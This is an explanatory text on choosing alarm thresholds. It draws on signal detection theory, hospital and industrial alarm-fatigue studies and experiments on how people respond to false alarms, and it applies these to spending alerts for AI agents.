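Some researchers have used mutual information to choose a threshold directly. Casagrande and colleagues describe how Eugene Somoza and Douglas Mossman did this for a test of depression based on the timing of dream sleep. The method is convenient because it doesn't require judging how bad each error is, but this is also its main weakness. Asch and colleagues objected that patients care whether their chance of disease is 10% or 90%, although the two are equally uncertain. I. J. Good and W. I. Card, who brought information theory to medical diagnosis in 1971, had treated information as a substitute for harms and benefits that are hard to estimate, so an owner who can estimate them does not need the substitute.

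The harm from an error is how much worse things turn out than they would have with the right decision. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of someone who looks at the sky each morning to decide whether to cycle or drive to work. If they hate getting wet, they should drive at the first sign of cloud.

For the agents, let p be the base rate, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. The expected cost per agent is

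(1 − p) × F × (false alarm rate) + p × M × (miss rate).

Suppose the owner raises the limit by a tiny amount. The careful agents that were just above it are no longer false alarms, which saves money in proportion to (1 − p) × F × (density of careful agents at the limit). The careless agents that were just above it become misses, which costs money in proportion to p × M × (density of careless agents at the limit). Raising the limit is worthwhile as long as the saving is larger. At the cheapest setting the two amounts are equal, which gives the rule

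density of careless agents / density of careful agents = ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M).

*Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* derives the same kind of condition for the threshold that earns the most reward. The animals in that study sorted stimuli into two categories.

The left side of the rule is the likelihood ratio of a score exactly at the limit. The likelihood ratio of a violation is different because it covers every score above the limit. At a limit of 1, the two densities are equal, so the ratio at the limit is 1, but the ratio for a violation is 5.3.

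For the two bell curves, the ratio at a limit t is e^(2t − 2). If the two errors are equally bad, the right side of the rule is 9 and the best limit is 2.1. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the right side is 1 and the best limit is 1.0. The table shows the expected errors among 10,000 agents, of which 1,000 are careless, and gives each false alarm a weight of 1.

| Limit | False alarms | Misses | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 9 |
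|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,428 | 159 | 1,587 | 2,859 |
| 1.4 | 727 | 274 | 1,001 | 3,193 |
| 2.1 | 161 | 540 | 701 | 5,021 |
| No limit | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

If a miss and a false alarm are weighted equally, the most informative limit, 1.4, gives a total loss no lower than having no limit. It identifies 726 careless agents, but the false alarms cancel the benefit. If a miss is weighted nine times as heavily as a false alarm, the total loss at 1.4 is only 12% higher than at the best limit. The most informative limit also gives the lowest total loss when a miss is weighted about four times as heavily as a false alarm.

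The owner needs only a rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is three to nine times as bad, the best limit lies between 1.0 and 1.5, and any limit in that range will be nearly as good as the best one.

In the spending case, a false alarm took ten minutes of a reviewer's time, worth perhaps $15, and a miss cost $280. With 2% of tasks careless, the right-hand side of the rule is 49 × 15 / 280, or about 2.6. The owner should therefore set the alert at the spending amount that is 2.6 times as common among careless tasks as among careful ones. To find that amount, the owner needs records of both kinds of task.

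### Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

Many dangers that guardrails are meant to catch are rarer than one careless agent in ten. With the limit at 1, careless agents commit 37% of violations if 10% of agents are careless, 5% if 1% are, and 0.5% if 0.1% are.

Even a much better detector has this problem. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) describes a hypothetical air cargo scanner that detects 90% of explosives and gives a false alarm on 5% of harmless items. Of 10,100 items, 100 contain a threat. The scanner flags 90 of these and 500 harmless items, so only 15% of its alarms are correct. Cazares notes that developers may consider such a system good because they look at the two error rates, while the people who answer its alarms find it wrong most of the time.

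The odds form of the calculation shows that at least half of the alarms will be correct only if the likelihood ratio of an alarm is at least (1 − p) / p, where p is the proportion of items that are dangerous. This ratio is 99 when one item in a hundred is dangerous, so even a detector that missed nothing would need a false alarm rate of about 1% or less. If one item in a thousand were dangerous, the rate would have to be about 0.1% or less.

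The useful measure of a pass from the scanner is how much it reduces the risk that an item is harmful, which here falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 950. Of the items that pass, 99.9% are harmless, but that figure is high mainly because 99% of all items were harmless before the scan. Likewise, an owner who reports that 99.9% of compliant agents were careful should also report what share of all agents were careful.

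Test results can hide the problem if the test contains too many dangerous cases. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) evaluated a detector of failed agent runs on 165 runs, of which 144 (87%) had failed. Between 97% and 99% of its flags were correct, but the paper warns that no real deployment has such a failure rate. Those figures imply a likelihood ratio of roughly 5 to 14. If 1% of runs failed, only about 5% to 13% of the flags would be correct.

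A test with many dangerous cases is still a good way to measure the error rates, because a realistic sample might contain only two or three. Cazares suggests making half of the test cases dangerous, measuring the hit rate and the false alarm rate, and then calculating the predictive value with a realistic base rate.

The owner also has to decide what counts as one case. A cargo scanner checks separate items, but for a monitor that watches a continuous stream, Cazares points out that nobody can count how often it correctly raised no alarm. For an agent, the unit could be a task, a session or a day, and the false alarm rate will differ for each. If there is no natural unit, the number of false alarms per day is a better measure.

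*Structural Baselines* recommends choosing the threshold by how many alarms the staff can handle. It sets its own threshold at a percentile of normal runs, which requires no examples of failure. Suppose the company has 1,000 agents, 100 of them careless, and can review 50 a month. A limit of about 2.3 would produce 50 alarms, about 40 of them correct. But about 60 careless agents would stay within the limit, so their compliance would be poor evidence of care. Data from normal runs alone can be used to set the false alarm rate but not to estimate the miss rate.

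### Two tests in series

One remedy is to send only the flagged cases to a second test. In Cazares's example, a more expensive scanner rechecks the 590 items that the first one flagged. It detects 88 of the 90 threats among them and flags 20 of the 500 harmless items.

| | First scanner alone | Both in series |
|---|---|---|
| Threats detected | 90 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| False alarms | 500 | 20 |
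| Share of alarms that are correct | 15% | 81% |

The second scanner is more accurate, but it also checks items that are more likely to contain a threat. About one in 6.5 of them does, compared with one in 100 at the first scanner. The alarms' likelihood ratios, 18 for the first and about 24 for the second, multiply, so together they raise the odds of a threat from 1:99 to 4.4:1.

The drawback is a slightly lower hit rate, because the second scanner never sees the ten threats that the first one missed. The first test should therefore have a tight threshold, so that it misses few threats, and the second can have a looser one. The first test also has to use few resources, since every case goes through it. The two-stage classifier that checks actions in Claude Code uses the same idea.

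The ratios multiply in this way only if the second test brings new evidence. Suppose the company gives each agent a second score that separates careful agents from careless ones as well as the first does, and that within each group the two scores' errors are unrelated. With both limits at 1, 71% of careless agents and 2.5% of careful ones cross both, so 76% of the final alarms are correct, up from 37% with the first score alone. If the second score were the same bill in another currency, it would flag the same agents, and the share of correct alarms would stay at 37%.

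Real tests usually lie between these two cases. Benish analyses a study of 1,057 patients with suspected clots, in which doctors used a clinical risk index and a blood test. On average, the index alone provided 0.111 bits and the blood test alone 0.125. Together they provided 0.197, slightly less than the sum, because their information partly overlapped. When the index was low and the blood test negative, the probability of a clot fell from 18% to 0.9%. When the index was high and the blood test negative, the probability was 23%, close to the original 18%.

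An owner should therefore measure the second test's error rates on cases that the first test has flagged. A reviewer who catches nearly all careless tasks in a random sample may do much worse on flagged tasks, because even the careful ones look suspicious.

### Graded limits and recorded distances

A yes-or-no limit treats all violations alike. In the example, agents that score 1.1 and 2.9 both cross a limit of 1, and an owner who sees only whether each agent complied would give both a 37% probability of carelessness. With the actual scores, the probabilities are 12% and 83%. The same owner would give an agent that scores 0.9 a 2% probability because it complied, but the probability given its score is 8%, close to the 12% for the agent that scored 1.1.

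Benish shows the same loss in a common heart test, which measures how far one segment of the electrocardiogram drops during exercise. Doctors often call a drop of 1 millimetre or more positive, and a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 4.4. But this category includes both drops between 1 and 1.5 millimetres, which have a ratio of about 2, and drops of 2.5 or more, which have a ratio of 39. For most patients, the single cutoff loses about a third of the information that six grades would provide.

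Two limits instead of one recover much of what a single limit loses. If the company draws lines at scores of 1 and 2, the agents fall into three groups:

| Score | Share of agents | Probability of carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 77% | 2% |
| 1 to 2 | 16% | 22% |
| Above 2 | 7% | 71% |

The company could leave the first group alone, look briefly at the second and investigate the third. The three grades provide 0.178 bits of information on average, compared with 0.149 for the best single limit. Another limit at 3 would add only 0.005 bits.

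Recording each agent's exact score provides 0.205 bits, and the best yes-or-no limit loses a little over a quarter of that. The share lost is greater when the groups overlap more. Benish finds that with a d′ of 1 and a base rate of 20%, the best cutoff keeps 0.071 of 0.106 bits, a loss of about a third.

Recording the score takes little extra work, because the system already measures spending to compare it with the limit. The owner can still use a single limit to decide when someone should review an agent, and record how far above or below it each agent's spending falls, including for agents that comply. If the base rate or the costs differ from what the owner assumed, the owner can recalculate the best limit from the same records. The method requires an unenforced limit, because enforcement would stop agents at the limit, leaving no record of how much more they would have spent.

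## Resetting alarm limits from recorded data in hospitals and plants

Hospitals and industrial plants often recalculate their alarm limits from stored measurements. Engineers record the raw signal, such as a patient's oxygen level second by second, not just the alarms. They replay the recording under other limits and delays, and count how many alarms each setting would have triggered and how many dangerous events it would have missed. Then they change the default on the monitors and check what happens to patients. Most of the hospital studies record signals and count alarms thoroughly, but few count missed events. They are therefore a better guide to reducing alarms than to keeping patients as safe while doing so.

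### What the recordings revealed

A bedside monitor in intensive care tracks heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and oxygen, and raises an alarm when a value stays out of range for a few seconds. For their 2014 paper *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues stored everything these monitors measured in the five adult intensive care units of a San Francisco hospital in March 2013. The 77 beds produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day by the paper's count, about one every eight minutes.

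Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six dangerous heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. When a monitor had reported a stopped heart, for example, they checked whether blood pressure dropped to near zero at that moment and searched all seven electrical leads for a heartbeat the software had missed. These checks required the raw signals, which the hospital had kept.

The 88.8% is the share of alarms that were wrong, so the positive predictive value was 11.2%. It is not a false alarm rate, which for a continuous signal requires first dividing the signal into cases.

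Correct alarms could also be useless. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can kill, 93% were what hospital staff call nonactionable, because the episodes were too short to need treatment.

Some of the excess alarms came from the hospital's own settings. The hospital had lowered the upper limit for heart rate from the manufacturer's 150 beats a minute to 130. It had also added a sound to several alarms that the manufacturer had left as silent messages, including the one for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that persists in some patients. Staff learn nothing new from repeated alarms for those patients, and Drew and colleagues recommend an alarm only when the rhythm starts or stops.

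Other false alarms occurred because heartbeats were too weak in some leads for the software to count, though clear in others. Changing the alarm limits cannot fix this, but software that used all the leads would raise d′.

A limit can also suit one patient but not another. In *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026) studied 49 preterm newborns in a Nairobi hospital. The default alarm limits for oxygen saturation, a measure of how much oxygen the blood carries, were 85% and 96%. Half of all readings fell outside that range, about 44% above it and 6% below it.

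The upper limit makes sense for a preterm infant on extra oxygen, because too much oxygen can damage the eyes. An infant breathing ordinary air doesn't run this risk and a reading of 100% is reassuring, so every high-oxygen alarm is false wherever the upper limit is set. The study's protocol recommended switching off the upper limit for these infants, but staff did not do so consistently. The paper doesn't report the high readings separately for infants with and without extra oxygen, so we can't tell how many alarms the unit would have avoided by following the protocol.

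In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) counted 396,011 alarms in two months in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff there also said that limits should be fitted to each patient but rarely were. Masabo and colleagues propose a default upper limit of 95% for infants on oxygen and none for other infants.

The paper's other proposal is a 15-second delay to filter out brief alarms. Of the 565,413 alarms in the study, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. This proposal is harder to assess because the default settings listed in the paper already include a 15-second delay. Perhaps the delay wasn't working, or perhaps the recorded durations start only after the delay, in which case a two-second alarm means the reading was out of range for 17 seconds. The unit would need to find out which before it could predict what a new delay would do.

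### Replaying the readings

Suppose a hospital wants to test a low-oxygen alarm limit of 88% with a 15-second delay. A program goes through a patient's stored readings in order and starts a timer when one falls below 88%. If the readings recover within 15 seconds, the program resets the timer. Otherwise it counts one alarm. It can then repeat this on the same readings with a limit of 87% or a delay of 20 seconds, without exposing any patient to a bad setting.

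Welch (2011), in *An Evidence-Based Approach to Reduce Nuisance Alarms and Alarm Fatigue*, compared alarm limits using 32 million blood oxygen readings from patients recovering from surgery on general wards. Compared with a 90% limit and no delay, lowering the limit to 88% removed 45% of alarms, and lowering it to 85% removed 75%. Keeping the limit at 90% and adding a 15-second delay removed 70%, because most dips recover within seconds. Combining the 88% limit with the 15-second delay removed over 85%. Another table in the paper gives 68% for the delay alone and 83% for the combination, so the figures are approximate.

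Welch also estimates that the combination would cut alarms from 250 per patient per day to 38. The 250 is itself an estimate, based on an average patient's readings being below 90% for 63 minutes a day and an assumption that each dip lasted 15 seconds.

Welch writes that the new settings preserve actionable alarms, but the data could not establish this because, as he acknowledges, the recordings did not capture which alarms had required treatment. With a limit of 85%, a patient who stayed at 86% all night would never set off an alarm, and counting alarms can't show whether that matters medically. Welch was a vice president at Masimo, which makes the monitors used in the study.

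Welch, Kanter and colleagues (2015) extended the method to 3,430 patients and several vital signs in *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization*. The table gives part of their forecast of oxygen alarms per patient per day.

| Delay | Limit 81% | Limit 83% | Limit 85% | Limit 87% | Limit 89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 12.3 | 28.8 |
| 30 seconds | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 9.6 | 22.8 |
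| 40 seconds | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 17.5 |

Tightening the limit by two points produces about twice as many alarms or more, while doubling the delay from 20 to 40 seconds removes about 40% of them. A hospital that wants about one alarm a day could choose 81% with 20 seconds or 83% with 40 seconds. The first setting misses a patient who stays at 82% for hours, and the second misses one who drops to 70% for half a minute. Because the two settings produce nearly the same number of alarms, the hospital can't use alarm counts to choose between these risks.

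An alarm system can use several limits, each with its own delay. Aagaard, Aasvang and Meyhoff (2024), in *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities*, a review of wireless monitoring on hospital wards, describe a Danish system that waits 60 minutes before sounding an alarm when oxygen saturation is below 92%, ten minutes below 88%, five below 85% and one below 80%. In a study of 716 patients, removing faulty signals reduced the median from 137 alarms per patient per day to 101, and adding duration rules of this kind reduced it to 19. The reviewers object that the study did not calculate how the change affected sensitivity (the share of dangerous cases the system classifies correctly) and specificity (the same share for harmless cases).

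A replay should also be checked at a hospital that did not supply the data. Welch and colleagues did this with 36 patients. The total was close to the forecast, at 10.6 alarms per patient per day against 10.3, but the forecasts for individual vital signs were less accurate.

| Vital sign | Forecast alarms per patient per day | Alarms at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Breathing rate | 0.6 | 0.6 |
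| Oxygen | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| Blood pressure | 1.9 | 7.6 |

The forecast was about three times too high for heart rate and oxygen and four times too low for blood pressure, but the errors happened to cancel in the total. The paper attributes them to improved sensor software and to more patients having their blood pressure measured. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the matching total weak evidence for the method. The study did not assess whether the suppressed alarms had mattered, and its authors worked for the monitor's manufacturer.

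The same change to an alarm limit can have very different effects in different places. Gross (2011), in *Alarms Research*, found that loosening the oxygen limit from 90% to 85% removed 36% of oxygen alarms, about half of what Welch found. *Assessment of Remote Vital Sign Monitoring and Alarms*, a study of patients monitored at home, found that tightening the limit from 91% to 92% increased alarms by about a third. A hospital therefore needs to test new limits on its own recorded readings rather than rely on percentages from elsewhere.

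Gross also found that the standard limits caused few alarms for most patients but very many for a small number. Those patients are the best candidates for individual limits. AHRQ PSNet, the patient safety site of a US government health agency, likewise advises hospitals to fit the default limits to each ward's patients and then adjust them for individuals.

A hospital can also reduce alarms by averaging each reading with earlier ones, but this alters the record too. In ten infants, *Alarms, oxygen saturations, and SpO2 averaging time in the NICU* estimated that averaging over 16 seconds instead of 2 would produce 53% fewer alarms, each 2.15 times as long on average, so total alarm time would barely change. The longer average merges several short dips into one long, shallow one. Keeping the 2-second average and adding a 15-second delay removed 67% of alarms and recorded the infants' oxygen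 more accurately.

### Counting the events a new setting misses

Counting missed alarms requires knowing which patients deteriorated. In *Adaptive threshold-based alarm strategies for continuous vital signs monitoring*, van Rossum, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2021) searched the clinical records of 39 patients recovering from surgery in Amsterdam for complications such as pneumonia, and found 18 during the monitored period. A patch on the chest measured heart rate, breathing and temperature every two minutes, and an alarm required seven abnormal readings in a row, or about 14 minutes.

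The original setting produced 83 alarms, or 0.49 per patient per day. An alarm matched the complication in 11 of the 18 cases, and came before the diagnosis in seven of those 11. The researchers then applied other alarm rules to the same readings, five of which are shown here.

| Rule | Alarms per patient per day | Complications with an alarm | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.49 | 61% | 59% |
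| 12 abnormal readings instead of 7 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| Higher upper limits by day | 0.35 | 50% | 66% |
| Lower lower limits at night | 0.45 | 61% | 55% |
| Limits fitted to each patient's first day | 1.81 | 78% | 83% |
| Alarm on a rapid change, not a level | 3.47 | 78% | 94% |

The longer delay halved the number of alarms but missed two complications that the original rule had caught. Over the study, it avoided about 40 alarms, or 20 for each complication missed. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how harmful a missed complication is compared with an unnecessary alarm. The night-time change is easier to recommend because it removed a few alarms without missing any additional complications.

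Setting each patient's alarm limits at the highest and lowest values from their first 24 hours nearly quadrupled the number of alarms. A patient with a steady first day therefore got a narrow range. Individual limits reduce alarms only if the standard limits were too tight for that patient.

Three changes that had each reduced both alarms and detections on their own had the opposite effect when combined, raising the detected share to 72% and the alarms to 0.59 a day. The paper calls this remarkable and suggests that the effects depend on the whole design. One possible explanation is the rule for repeat alarms, which required five normal readings first. Under a tight limit, a patient whose heart rate stays high might set off one alarm days before the complication and none after that. Under a looser limit, the reading could return to normal and later set off a new alarm closer to the complication.

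With only 18 complications, each case changes the detection rate by more than five percentage points. The researchers also chose the best version of each rule using the same 39 patients on whom they reported its performance, which tends to make the results look better than they should. The study's method is more useful to other hospitals than its settings.

### What happened after hospitals changed their limits

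Boston Medical Center removed many lower-level alarms that needed no immediate response on a 24-bed cardiac ward. According to Fox News' *Boston hospital works to eliminate alarm fatigue*, alarms there fell from 88,000 a week to 10,000, or from about 520 per bed per day to 60. When the hospital extended the change to all its medical and surgical wards, weekly alarms fell from 1 million to 400,000. This 60% reduction was smaller than the 89% on the first ward, so a forecast based on that ward would have overestimated the effect across the hospital.

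These figures are alarm counts. Whalen and colleagues, who ran the pilot, also reported no harm from missed events on the monitors. That is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than a search for missed deterioration, because a patient may get worse and recover without anyone connecting it to a monitor that didn't alarm.

Aagaard and colleagues summarise a study of 736 neurological and neurosurgical patients in which researchers aimed for two alarms per patient per day. Staff gave feedback, and the researchers adjusted the limits in four rounds until the rate reached 2.3. By then, an oxygen alarm required a reading below 85% for 90 seconds, and a heart rate alarm required more than 150 beats a minute for 15 seconds.

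Hitting the target is weak evidence of safety, since the researchers could have reached any number by loosening the limits far enough. Compared with the five months before the system arrived, there were fewer calls to the emergency response team, fewer transfers to intensive care and fewer unplanned deaths, though the last two differences could have been due to chance. Emergency calls may have fallen because fewer patients deteriorated or because staff noticed fewer of those who did. The comparison also includes the effect of introducing the whole monitoring system, so it can't isolate the effect of the final limits. The reviewers note that the study gave no figures for sensitivity or specificity.

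Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire chose a much looser oxygen limit, 80%, with a 15-second delay at the bedside and another 15 seconds before a nurse's pager sounded. Welch reports that emergency team calls on one orthopaedic ward fell by 68% from the previous year and transfers to intensive care fell by 50%. There were about four alarms per patient per day. Because the hospital had also improved its sensors and begun sending alarms straight to the assigned nurse, the results suggest that a loose limit can work well in a careful system, but they don't show that 80% is safer than 88%. Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* describes a later replay of over 150,000 hours, in which the 80% limit produced 88% fewer alarms than the 88% limit would have, though this figure alone shows only how much quieter the ward was.

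Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, reviewed nine intensive care studies and found the same gap. The studies mostly measured alarm numbers, alarm fatigue and nurses' knowledge, and rarely measured what happened to patients. In one study, adjusting heart and breathing limits by about 15% cut nonactionable alarms by up to 43%. In another, alarms became more frequent after staff fitted the limits to each patient, as also happened in the Amsterdam replay. Ferreira and colleagues warn against treating fewer alarms as safer care, and cite a meta-analysis that found such programmes had only a small overall effect on alarm frequency. So the large reductions at Boston and Dartmouth are probably not typical.

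### Delay timers and deadbands in plants

Engineers in refineries and chemical plants face the same choice with alarms on temperatures, pressures and levels. They design each alarm around its false alarm rate, its missed alarm rate, and its detection delay, which is the time from the start of a fault to the alarm.

An alarm limit can be set by working backwards from the harm it should prevent. For a tank that overflows at 100%, if a fault can raise the level by one point a minute and an operator needs 20 minutes to find and close the right valve, the alarm has to sound at 80% or lower. Each minute of delay in detecting the rise uses up one point of that margin.

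A delay timer sounds the alarm only after several readings in a row have crossed the limit. Suppose the sensor takes one reading a second. In normal running, splashing pushes 5% of readings over the limit, and during a fault 80% of readings are over it. If each reading's error is independent of the last, the timer has these effects:

| Readings in a row required | Average time to a false alarm | Average detection delay | Five-second faults missed |
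|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 0.03% |
| 3 | 2.3 hours | 4.8 seconds | 28% |
| 5 | 39 days | 10 seconds | 67% |

Requiring five readings turns a useless alarm into a good one and delays it by about nine seconds, which hardly matters when the operator has 20 minutes. The same timer would be a bad choice if a five-second fault could do damage, because it would miss two in three of those faults.

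The gain depends heavily on successive readings being independent. If a pump starting up makes the liquid splash for a minute, many readings in a row will cross the limit and a five-second timer will not help. Real disturbances often persist like this, so engineers replay recorded readings rather than rely on the formula alone.

A deadband deals with a different nuisance, an alarm that keeps switching on and off because the reading hovers around the limit. It sets a separate, lower value at which the alarm clears. Suppose the tank's readings are 79.6, 80.3, 79.7, 80.4, 79.5, 80.2 and 77.8. With a single limit at 80, the alarm sounds three times. With a two-point deadband, it sounds once, at 80.3, and stays on until the level falls below 78. A timer that required two readings in a row above 80 would not have sounded the alarm at all.

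Unlike a timer, a deadband does not delay the first alarm, but it can prevent later ones. If the level falls to 79 and then climbs to 95, no new alarm sounds, because the old one never cleared. The Amsterdam monitors also limited repeat alarms, but they used time instead of distance from the limit, requiring five normal readings before the same alarm could sound again.

### Alarm targets and the action each alarm demands

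Three documents guide this work in industry: the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users. Under all three, an alarm should require a response from the operator. In the review that ISA-18.2 calls rationalization, engineers record each alarm's likely cause, the action the operator should take, the time available, and the consequence of doing nothing. A signal that requires no action from the operator should not be an alarm, although the system can still record it.

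That review would have dealt with several of the hospital problems, because nurses don't need to act on an oxygen saturation reading of 100% from an infant breathing ordinary air, or on repeated alarms for a heart rhythm the patient has had all week.

The documents also recommend that one operator receive no more than about one alarm every ten minutes on average in normal operation, or roughly 150 a day. ISA-18.2 treats about 300 a day as the most an operator can manage. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood. By comparison, a single bed in Drew's study produced 187 audible alarms a day.

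This kind of target measures the load on the operator, not the quality of the alarms. A plant can meet it by silencing the wrong alarms, and a hospital can meet it by loosening a limit too far. An average can also look acceptable even if the alarms are useless in an emergency, when operators most need them.

The standard example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. According to the 1997 report by the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, a lightning storm disturbed the plant that morning. A valve then stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, and operators kept pumping liquid into a vessel that could not drain. The liquid overfilled a drum on the way to the flare, the tower where the refinery burns off waste gas, and broke a corroded pipe. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring twenty-six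 people, none seriously.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, one every two or three seconds. Of the plant's 2,040 alarms, 87% were high priority, so the priorities gave operators little help in choosing which alarm to deal with first. The report concluded that the refinery had too many alarms and had prioritised them poorly. It also criticised screens that gave no overview of the process.

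Many of those alarms may have correctly indicated that a value had crossed its limit. But a single disturbance can push hundreds of connected values over their limits, so the 275 alarms provided far fewer than 275 independent pieces of evidence. Once the operators knew the plant was in trouble, they learned little from most further alarms. They needed to know that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it.

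Better limits on individual alarms would not have been enough, and replaying data from ordinary days would not have exposed the problem. Engineers also need to replay data from past upsets and count how many alarms arrive together.

### What carries over to limits on agents

An owner of AI agents can copy much of this procedure. Using records from an unenforced alert, the owner can replay a month of tasks with alerts at $30, $50 and $80, then count the alerts each setting would have raised and the tasks already known to be careless that it would have missed. The owner can also ask, as the plants do, whether anyone would act on an alert. If not, the owner should keep the measurement and drop the alert.

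Delay timers suit quantities that can recover harmlessly, such as an oxygen reading, which usually comes back after a ten-second dip, or an agent's rate of spending, which can jump while the agent reads a large file. They don't suit actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database.

Replaying recorded data against a new limit is less reliable for agents than for patients, because an agent may work differently once its limit changes. A patient's oxygen level does not adapt to the limit, so if a hospital moves the alarm from 90% to 88%, last month's readings remain a reasonable guide to next month's as long as the patients are similar.

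Hospital recordings have a milder form of this problem because nurses respond to alarms. Suppose a monitor sounds at 90%, a nurse turns up the oxygen, and the reading falls to 87% before recovering. A replay with the limit at 85% shows no alarm and no harm, although the reading might have kept falling without the nurse. A replay can therefore make a looser limit look safer than it is if staff were acting on a tighter one during the recording. The same applies to an agent whose owner used to step in at $50. Before concluding that an alert at $80 would have been enough, the owner should exclude the tasks that someone interrupted, since nobody knows what they would have cost.

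## How reviewers respond when most alarms are false

An alarm prevents harm only if someone acts on it, and people act less readily on alarms that are usually wrong. A threshold that is correct in theory can therefore fail to prevent harm.

Suppose the owner of the spending agent lowers the alert threshold from $50 to $30. At $50, 1,000 tasks produced 65 alerts, 16 of them for careless tasks. At $30, there might be 200 alerts, 19 for careless tasks. A reviewer who opens every alert would catch three more careless tasks at $30, but only about one alert in ten would be correct, down from one in four. If the reviewer starts skipping one alert in six at random, they would catch slightly fewer careless tasks on average than if they had opened every alert at $50.

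### Experiments with unreliable alarms

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, had people respond to warnings while doing a tracking task, with bonuses and penalties based on both tracking accuracy and response speed. When most warnings were correct, people responded quickly. As the share of correct warnings (the positive predictive value) fell, response times split into a fast group and a slow group, and at the lowest values most were slow. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, add that most responses were still quick when 39% of the warnings were correct, but not at 25%.

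Getty and colleagues found these strategies close to optimal for the payments on offer. Attending to a warning took effort away from the tracking task, so responding slowly to a warning that was probably false made sense.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. The rest responded to all alarms or to none. Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, and ignoring a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one, then responding to every alarm is right 75% of the time, while responding to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time.

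Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of alarms in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. In the first of four experiments, 56 students ordered chemicals while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. They had five seconds to send each container back or let it pass, and could not check whether an alarm was correct. In every group, the system flagged 80% of bad containers and 40% of good ones. The groups differed only in the share of containers that were bad, so the share of correct alarms ranged from 10% to 90%.

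By the second half of the experiment, students responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were correct, and to almost all of them when 70% or 90% were correct. The alarm's threshold and error rates were the same throughout. A reviewer may therefore stop responding to an alert because careless tasks have become rarer, even if the alert itself hasn't changed.

Students differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Of the 35 students for whom at most half of the alarms were correct, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, three responded to nearly all, and 16 were in between. Ignoring alarms was often the better choice. Students earned two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, so when 30% of alarms were correct, ignoring an alarm gained 0.8 points on average and responding lost 0.8.

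Real alarms rarely have such even stakes. In the spending case, a needless review costs $15 and a missed careless task costs $280, so the owner wants every alert opened as long as more than about one in 20 is correct. The reviewer may be less willing to open them all, because each review takes ten minutes of their own working day, while the company bears the $280 loss.

In the second experiment, students could check the data behind an alarm before deciding, and they ignored far fewer alarms. This remained true when checking took more effort, though the amount of other work also affected the result. An alert that lists the failed steps behind a $60 bill may therefore get a better response than one that gives only the amount.

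### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Meyer distinguishes acting on a warning from relying on its absence. This suggests that false alarms give people a reason to doubt a warning, and misses a reason to doubt its absence. If people kept these two kinds of doubt separate, someone who got many false alarms would respond slowly to alarms but still relax when there were none.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran an experiment with 32 students, who used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge failed, meaning it went out of its safe range, in 40 of the 80 trials. Some students had no alarm, some had a perfect one, and two groups had alarms that were right in only 60% of trials. One of these alarms caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, and the other gave no false alarms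 but missed 32 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

| Alarm | Time to respond to a failure when the alarm sounded | Students' d′ for spotting failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 seconds (same trials, no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| Misses only | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |
| False alarms only | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |

False alarms made students take about four times as long to respond to an alarm, while misses did not slow them. Students with the false-alarm system still agreed with 93% of its true alarms, so they probably spent the extra time checking the gauge. They were also worse at spotting failures than students who had no alarm.

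Dixon and colleagues measured reliance on silence by how well students followed the target before anything had happened. Tracking error averaged 182 for students whose alarm missed failures, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for those with a perfect alarm or none. That fits Meyer's distinction, since the first group had good reason to keep looking at the gauge.

But the tracking error was 243 with the alarm that gave false alarms, even though that alarm never missed a failure, so its silence could be trusted completely. The difference between 182 and 243 could be due to chance, but the difference between 243 and the error with a perfect alarm could not. False alarms had damaged both kinds of trust. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses and come to see the whole system as unreliable, or that the frequent interruptions did the damage.

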